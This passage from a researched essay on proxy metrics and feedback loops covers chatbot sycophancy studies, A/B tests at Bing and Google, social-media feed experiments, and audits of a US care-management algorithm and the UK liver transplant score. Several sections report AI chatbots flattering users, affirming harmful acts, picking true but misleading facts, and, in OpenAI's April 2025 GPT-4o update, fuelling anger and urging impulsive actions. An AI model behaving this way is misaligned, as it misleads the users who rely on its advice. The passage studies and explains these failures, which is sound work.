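Each message multiplies the odds she gives the claim by 1.5 or divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% confident in the falsehood once misleading messages outnumber accurate ones by 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic one, if *q* is her current confidence in the truth, the chance that the next message points towards the truth is

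*πq* + 0.6 × (1 − *π*).

Suppose *π* is 0.8. At the start *q* is 0.5, and the chance that the first message is accurate is 52%. If that message is misleading, *q* drops to 0.4 and the chance to 44%, so the next message is more likely to mislead her further. If the first message is accurate, *q* rises to 0.6 and the chance to 60%. Small early differences therefore tend to grow, and simulated users move towards near-certainty in one direction or the other.

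Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (*π*). Even when *π* was 0.1, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When *π* was 1, half of users did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer at every level, so agreeing with users added to the number misled.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced these spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. With two facts available, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way. The chatbot can therefore show a user who states the false view a true but misleading fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. An informed user tries to work out how sycophantic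 it is, but its messages are her only evidence.

Chandra and colleagues argue that people could resist such a chatbot no better than an ideal reasoner could. This holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot. Someone who also asks a doctor or reads a newspaper has information that the simulated user lacks and might avoid a spiral despite reasoning less well.

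## Randomised experiments with people and online services

Randomised experiments with real people can test the simulations' assumptions about users, such as whether they prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Online companies run thousands of these experiments, which they call A/B tests, to choose between versions of a product. A few have also used them to find out whether a change that improves a metric at first harms the service later.

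### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another language model classified the replies. Among replies that took a clear position, the score was the share that affirmed the user's action.

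On average, the models affirmed the user's action in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the harmful statements. The paper reports that, across the whole study, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero by design and a percentage increase over zero is undefined.

Most replies to two of the three kinds of prompt took no clear position. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted towards the score, so a model that scored 47% explicitly endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful statements. That fraction may understate the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

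The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect, on seven-point scales, of the affirming version compared with the critical one.

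| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of reply | Willingness to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. When people discussed their own conflicts, the effects were smaller, and willingness to repair fell by about 10%.

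Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling participants that a person wrote the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. Participants rated advice more highly when they thought a person had written it, but sycophantic advice influenced them just as much when it was labelled as AI. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from this influence.

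The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones and had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the difference arose because affirming replies made people more confident and how much because critical replies made them less confident. They also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation or reply, not whether they later made up with anyone.

The preference for affirming replies matters because many developers train chatbots on users' ratings. If a company had run the live-chat experiment as an A/B test and kept the version with the higher quality rating, it would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot, with only about 400 users in each group. A reward model trained on the same ratings would probably have scored affirming replies more highly. Either way, the company would not have seen from the ratings that its users had become less willing to apologise.

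Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more sycophantic, but they did not train a chatbot on their participants' ratings. Their study therefore supports one step in the feedback loop, which is that real people prefer replies that make them feel less kindly towards others. Williams and colleagues had already tested the next step, training on ratings, but with simulated users set up to reward harmful replies.

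### How far a bare recommendation moves people

Many decision support systems give a short verdict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how such verdicts change people's beliefs. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the software arrives at its verdict.) Each of 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. After each estimate, an "AI Assistant" displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a $6 bonus.

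Participants moved their estimates an average of 7 percentage points towards the software's recommendation. Their first estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases and their revised estimates in 66.2%, while the software was right in 76.3%. They gained less than a third of the accuracy they would have gained by copying the software.

The changes varied widely around the average. When the software confirmed an estimate of at least 90%, participants changed it by less than one point. When it contradicted an estimate between 40% and 50%, they changed it by about 8 points. When it contradicted participants who had been nearly certain that someone was under 21, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.

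Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for judging these changes. The software displayed "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not. If its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, that verdict should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. An estimate of 45% should then rise to 69%, and an estimate of 2.5% to only about 7%. By this standard, participants responded too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. Responding so strongly when nearly certain may still have been sensible, because people whose first estimates were wrong 38% of the time had good reason to doubt their certainty.

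Kovach and colleagues gave half the participants details about the software, including its overall accuracy and how often it was right for each age group. This made no meaningful difference to how they used the recommendations. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the software's accuracy at 68% on average, below the 76% they had been given, and the uninformed group estimated it at 67%. The researchers also saw no change in how responsive participants were over the 160 rounds, which took about 40 minutes.

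These results suggest that people don't simply adopt whatever a system recommends. Participants who had been nearly certain stayed, on average, on their original side of 50% even after the software contradicted them. The software's influence was also beneficial, because the software was more accurate than most participants and nobody had tuned it to win their approval.

The same kind of influence does harm when the system's judgement is biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with AI systems amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the amplification both to how people perceive AI systems and to the systems' tendency to exaggerate the biases in human judgements. Participants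 were often unaware of the influence.

Software can exaggerate a bias even when its code has no faults. In an invented example, the college's advisers judge 55% of borderline students unready for statistics, when only 50% are. If nothing in the students' files tells them apart, software trained to give the most likely judgement will call all of them unready. Advisers who then move even slightly towards the software's verdicts will judge more students unready than before, and the next version will learn from those judgements.

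### Changing what a feed shows

Critics of social media argue that ranking posts by predicted clicks and viewing time makes users more hostile to their political opponents. Researchers can test this by changing the ranking for randomly chosen users and measuring affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

Several experiments with social media feeds have found no effect on polarisation. In trials run with Meta around the 2020 American election, researchers put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes affected polarisation. A more recent experiment switched users of X (formerly Twitter) between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. It also found no effect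 on polarisation, though results for engagement and political opinions were mixed.

Those trials mostly used settings that platforms already offered or could easily switch off. Researchers can also change the feed without the platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers built a browser extension that intercepts posts, sends them to an outside server for scoring, and displays them in a new order. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

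Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. Over six months during and after the 2024 American election campaign, they compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives among 9,386 users. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and a second did the same but also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third showed political posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth favoured posts predicted to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

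Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change. If scores are normally distributed, a random user with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random user without one about 50.8% of the time. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points, which Stray and colleagues compare with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

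Polarisation was one of ten primary outcomes, and its result was significant only at the 5% level. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the earlier experiment on X found a similar reduction, so chance seems a less likely explanation than it would from that figure alone.

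Users with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Time on Facebook would be expected to fall if its ranking was already close to the one that keeps people there longest. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not, and that a platform can sometimes reduce polarisation without reducing time spent.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The largest declines came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two alternatives that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may displace ones that users value. Reducing hostility and improving users' experience are both reasonable goals, but the same change helped the first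 and harmed the second, so a platform that replaced its engagement metric would still have to choose between them.

The experiment could change feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. It also did not change the incentives of people who write posts. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists might then write more constructively, but their experiment could not test this.

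### A search fault that raised revenue

In an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, metrics improved while the service got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a fault that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked more relevant next to bad results.

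Two of the company's main goals for Bing were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A team that judged the test by these numbers would have kept the fault. To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. More sessions per user is usually a good sign, because satisfied people return. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling, although fewer can mean that they have given up.

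Suppose 100 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, making 2,000 queries. A fault raises queries per session to 2.4, while frustration cuts sessions per user to 9.5, so the total rises to 2,280. If users later drop to 8 sessions each, the total falls to 1,920, below the original 2,000. A short test would show only the rise in total queries, but sessions per user would fall from the start, correctly indicating that the service had become worse.

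Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of the metric they used to judge tests at Bing. They argued that this fault would eventually lead customers to prefer a competitor, but they did not measure a long-term loss from it. They did follow users after two other tests. After a 47-day test, differences in sessions per user lasted about three weeks. In the other test, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. A temporary change to a search engine can therefore alter people's habits for much longer than many A/B tests last.

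Sessions per user is the better metric, but it is harder to use. For most metrics, running a test for longer includes more users and narrows the confidence interval. At Bing this did not work for sessions per user, because the variation between users grew along with the number of users. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many users per day. A company that needs results quickly therefore has a practical reason to prefer the number of queries or clicks, which can mislead it within weeks.

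Sometimes a metric improves only because the way it is recorded has changed. In another Bing test, extra code slightly delayed the next page after a click, and recorded clicks went up even though users were not clicking more. Some browsers discard the record of a click if the next page opens too quickly, and the delay gave more records time to arrive. A company that kept whichever version had the most recorded clicks would have made its search engine slower with no benefit.

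### How users learn to ignore adverts

Google had a similar problem with advertising. Showing more adverts on a page usually brings in more money at first, but users who see many poor ones may stop looking at adverts, a habit known as ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how this habit was measured.

Running an ordinary A/B test for several months was not enough to measure how users' learning affected their clicks. The number of clicks on any day also depends on how many adverts users see that day, the season and other changes to the service. These other influences were often larger than the effect of learning, and the researchers could not reliably adjust for them.

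Their first solution was to show both groups the same adverts once the test had ended. If people who had seen more adverts during the test now clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had learned. This worked well, but the test could take months and there was no result until it was over.

The second solution added a group that Google selected anew every day. Its members saw the new arrangement for that day only, so they had no time to form new habits. The following figures are invented.

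| Group | Adverts today | Adverts in previous months | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | Few | Few | 10 |
| Selected afresh each day | Many | Few | 12 |
| Long-term test group | Many | Many | 9 |

The first two groups have the same habits, so the difference between them, a gain of 2 clicks, is the immediate effect of showing more adverts. The last two groups see the same adverts today, so the difference between them, a loss of 3 clicks, is the effect of what users have learned. A brief test would find only the gain, but the eventual result is a net loss of 1 click.

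In 10 such studies, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a curve that flattened out over time. Hohnhold and colleagues found that an exponential curve described this fairly well:

learned effect after *t* days = final effect × (1 − e^(−*rt*)),

where *r* is the speed of learning. If half the change took 30 days, for example, a two-week test would detect only about 28% of it. Most of their studies therefore ran for about three months.

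Google used these results to change its metric. From 2011, its formula for choosing adverts took account of their long-term effect on users, and the company later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures, and all three worked at Google. Their studies also found that better adverts made users more willing to click, so short-term and long-term results could also agree.

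Heavy advertising does not necessarily make people value a service less. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of adverts. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes them as a holdout group, meaning users whom a company excludes from its changes to measure the changes' combined long-term effect. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without adverts and found no statistically significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. The survey could not include people who had already left because of the adverts, but it gives no sign that years of exposure made Facebook much less valuable to those who stayed.

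### Why few trials reach the retraining stage

These experiments measured people's responses to particular messages, rankings or page designs. Few trials have followed a recommendation system through several rounds of retraining and measured the underlying goal as well as the metric. Kovach and colleagues used the same software throughout, and Stray and colleagues compared five ranking methods chosen in advance. The platforms in Stray and colleagues' study presumably kept learning from participants' clicks on the altered feeds, but the experiment was not designed to isolate that effect.

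An A/B test can miss a feedback loop, however long it runs, if the groups share records, as in the Los Angeles policing trial. Search engines often rank an item partly by how often people have clicked on it for the same query. Musgrave, Han and Gupta point out in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* that the versions under test usually share these click records, so one group's clicks can affect what the other group sees.

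Suppose the college gives half its students the old advising tool and half a new one that favours the easier course, then retrains both tools on everyone's results. Because many students pass the easier course, the retrained old tool starts to recommend it too. The two groups then make more similar choices, and the college may conclude that the new tool made little difference, although it has changed the advice every student receives.

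Musgrave and colleagues at Amazon propose randomising search queries instead of users. All the clicks on a given query then come from one version, so that version learns from its own effects. A college could similarly keep separate records for each tool and retrain each tool only on data from the students it was used for, though each would then have less data.

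## Audits of systems in use: health care, transplants and social media

Most audits examine a system only once, so they can rarely show whether its metric was a poor proxy from the start or became worse through use. Repeated measurements can distinguish between these possibilities.

Suppose an auditor calculates how many of the invented college's students who pass every first-year course go on to earn a degree. The auditor does this before the college adopts the advising tool, after the tool's second version and after its fourth, and does the same at a similar college without the tool.

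| What happened | College with the tool | College without it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing was always a poor guide to a degree | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Passing became a worse guide through use of the tool | 70%, 60%, 50% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Something else changed, such as tuition fees | 70%, 60%, 50% | 70%, 60%, 50% |

An auditor who visited the college with the tool only in the final year would find 50% in every case.

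### A care programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The paper does not name the tool's manufacturer, but a news report in the AI Incident Database identifies it as Optum.

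Auditors of commercial software usually have to infer how it works from its output, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and training target. They also had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

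The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and its metric was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions favoured neither Black nor white patients. At the median score, for example, that care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

At the score that guaranteed a place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease were also more severe. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Predicting cost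 more accurately would have reproduced this gap.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping white patients just above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is widely quoted, but a ranking by illness would produce a different share, because the swaps never brought in sicker white patients from below the threshold. The swaps also relied on each patient's actual illnesses that year, which no software could have known in advance.

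A second test gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target between models. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Training target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
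|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, though the models found costly or sick patients about equally well. A buyer who chose the model that best predicted cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients. This was a realistic danger because the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms.

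Doctors made the final decision about most patients, but this did little to correct the racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by the paper's own test, the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

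The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. In a test on existing records, a new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build a better version together, but the paper does not report whether any hospital used it or whether patients' health improved.

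Much of the later research has also focused on corrections. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a US evidence review, included 58 studies, of which 41 covered only ways to reduce bias and 14 covered only algorithms' effects on disparities.

Cost was a poor proxy from the start because the gap in spending between Black and white patients did not depend on the software. Using the software could still make the proxy worse. These programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, so patients who enrol might look more expensive, and a retrained model might then give higher scores to similar patients. If the programme prevented hospital stays, it could have the opposite effect. Only 1.3% of the records came from enrolled patients, so either effect on the training data would probably be small. To check, an auditor would have to compare how ill Black and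 white patients with equal scores are after every retraining, in health systems with and without the programme.

### The UK's liver transplant score

In March 2018, the United Kingdom began offering most livers from donors who had died of brain injury through a single national list. Previously, livers went to a regional transplant centre, which chose among its patients mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes two expected benefits of the change, more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

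The new scheme ranks most adult patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as the difference between two estimates:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

Five years is also the upper limit, so any life beyond that adds nothing to the score. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 26 years and the older one 11. With the five-year limit, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older one 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

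Researchers modelled the effect using records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. Younger and older patients had equally severe liver disease on the standard scales, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high.

| Median prediction, in days | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
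| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The middle row explains most of the result. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that nearly every group is expected to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The score therefore ranks patients mainly by how soon they would die without one, although its designers wanted it to measure benefit as well as need. The designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

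Whether this is a fault depends on which of the scheme's two goals matters more. Ranking by urgency is a sensible way to prevent deaths on the waiting list, but a poor way to maximise years of life. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the developers simulated ranking patients by need, by survival after a transplant, and by benefit, which is the difference between the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced waiting-list deaths and produced the most years of life. But a simulation that counted years of life over the same five-year period could not have shown the effect of leaving out later years.

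In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that capping survival at five years would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's response.

Personnel Today, citing BBC figures, reports that before the new scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme, the difference grew to 156 days. NHS Blood and Transplant told BBC News that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

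The service also rejected a stronger claim, made by a liver specialist to the *Financial Times*, that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, the service said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 had received them in other ways. These figures refute the claim that young patients could never get a liver through the score, but they do not show that the score ranks young patients fairly.

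Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, apart from a period when it was suspended because of the pandemic. Of two otherwise identical patients, the model predicted that the one with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list and so had less need of a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues think this may have happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, which would be confounding in the original records. According to a reader's comment on their essay, Raj and colleagues defended part of the pattern in a published reply, arguing that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants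 because the cancer returns.

NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score's estimates in October 2022, and Narayanan and colleagues say this version corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations responded in April 2025 to a formal review of the scheme. They asked the service to reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years and consider patients' quality of life while they wait. They also asked whether the change for cancer patients had worked. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still working on changes arising from the review.

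This scheme has been monitored much more regularly than most systems. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, follows patients registered in each year since the launch.

| Patients who died on the list or became too ill to stay on it | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
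| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

Some years were better than before and some were not. Narayanan and colleagues mention follow-up studies which found that the scheme saved more lives than the old one. The ranges are consistent with that finding, but they do not establish a lasting improvement on their own. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. None of these figures measures the years of life that a younger patient might gain after the fifth year.

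The five-year limit and the cancer prediction were faults in the original design. The service could check whether the score also got worse through use by comparing waiting times by age in each year since 2018. A single jump in the age gap in 2018 would point to the design, while a gap that widened with each revision would suggest that use had made the score worse. The two averages that Personnel Today reports cannot distinguish these patterns. The comparison would need to allow for the months in 2020 when the usual ranking was suspended because of the pandemic, and for eight days in September 2019 when an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the ranking.

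Revising the score could cause problems because patients with high scores now tend to receive a liver quickly, so the records will contain less and less information about how long they would have lived without one. The risk seems limited so far because NHS Blood and Transplant based the revised model's baseline on patients who joined the list between 2013 and 2016, before the score could affect what happened to them.

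### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

Twitter, now called X, ranks posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, such as replying to a post or spending two minutes on it. The company's experiments had shown that this ranking kept people on the site longer than showing the newest posts first.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they wanted. They preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user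 about every tweet.

Comparing the engagement ranking with the chronological feed helps separate the algorithm's effect from users' choice of whom to follow. The table gives the difference between the two in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
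| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see more such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see more such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm succeeded on its own metric and was slightly better than the chronological feed at choosing tweets that people wanted. It did worse with political tweets, and it made readers both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected it to reduce anger because they thought a platform that tests for user loyalty would favour pleasant posts. The results held when they used GPT-4, a language model, instead of readers to judge the tweets' content. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the effects may differ across the whole platform.

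### The drawback of asking users

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from what users said they wanted. Users had been asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of the roughly 20 they were shown, and had answered "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No". The researchers selected the ten tweets with the best answers and broke ties at random.

This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. People's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

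Asking users what they want may therefore produce a more pleasant feed that exposes them to fewer opposing views. Stated preference is also a proxy, and a platform that optimised it strongly might reduce that exposure further. The effect may be specific to political loyalty, since Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

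The test may also have exaggerated the drawback because the researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them supplied by the engagement algorithm. A user might welcome polite posts from political opponents, but the set may have contained few. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and did not increase exposure to the user's own side. A platform would find such a feed harder to build, since few users answer surveys or click buttons such as "Do not recommend".

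The audit shows that engagement was an imperfect proxy in February 2023, but not whether it had become worse. If writers learn that angry posts spread further, they may write more of them, and those posts will appear in both feeds. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed by influencing whom people follow. Comparing the two feeds every year could therefore fail to detect this change. Suppose hostile tweets made up 20% of the engagement feed and 10% of the chronological one in the first year, then 30% and 20% three years later. The difference would still be 10 percentage points, although hostility had increased in both.

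Auditors would also need a comparison group that the algorithm had not affected. They could give a random group of new users only a chronological feed, then compare changes in the accounts these users follow with changes among other new users. The group would still see posts by people who wrote for the algorithm. To measure that effect, auditors would have to assign whole communities to different rankings and track what their members wrote, which the randomised experiments with feeds did not do.

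### Changing the goal to suit the tool

A developer can make a poor proxy look better by changing the goal. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) studied published designs for clinical decision support tools that learn from electronic health records. They looked for invalid target variables, which are outcomes the software predicts that do not represent what clinicians need to know.

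Kernahan and colleagues found that developers sometimes chose a target because the data were available, and that this could leave the tool unable to serve its clinical goal. Developers then used other goals to justify further work instead of abandoning the design. Vague descriptions of the model could also hide the mismatch between its target and the clinical goal. The researchers analysed articles about designs, so their findings do not show how often hospitals that use such tools redefine their own goals.

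In these designs, the proxy was invalid from the start and the stated goal changed later. The liver scheme is different because NHS Blood and Transplant defends it by pointing to lives saved, and preventing deaths on the waiting list was one of its original aims.

A change of goal can make repeated measurements misleading. Suppose the college later says its advising tool is meant to promote "success in courses" instead of degrees. The tool would then appear to meet its goal every year, even if its advice never changed and fewer students graduated. An auditor would notice the problem only by continuing to count degrees.

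## Case reports: a chatbot update, a care-length predictor and a news feed

Post-mortems, leaked memos and court filings can reveal things that audits usually cannot, such as what staff noticed and why managers kept a metric despite their doubts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which ran on the model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained updates to the model using several reward signals, which score its replies. Some measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

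The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally looked good, and a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but the release process did not test for it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

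OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

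The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because user approval counted in both the training and the test. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the model, so flattery could succeed in the test as it had in training. The testers' impressions did not depend on user approval.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, published on 2 May, was more cautious. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Some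 secondary accounts are firmer. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem specifically to the thumbs ratings.

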